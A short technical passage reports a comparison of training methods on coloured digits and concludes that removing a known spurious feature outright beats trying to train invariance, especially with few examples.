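Results from Zhou and colleagues allow a direct comparison between removing a known nuisance variable and trying to train a network not to rely on it. They trained networks on coloured digits and measured accuracy after the link between colour and label had changed. The last column shows accuracy when they removed the colour themselves.

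| Training examples | Ordinary training | Invariant risk minimisation | Adversarial method aimed at colour | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 69.0% | 72.0% | 74.5% | 82.0% |
| 2,000 | 90.0% | 91.0% | 91.5% | 93.0% |

With 500 examples, removing colour gained 13 points, while invariant risk minimisation gained only three. With 2,000 examples, the gains were three points and one point. Engineers should therefore remove a misleading variable directly if they know which one it is, can remove it cleanly and expect its link to the target to fail. If they have to find the variable first, they should expect only part of the gain.
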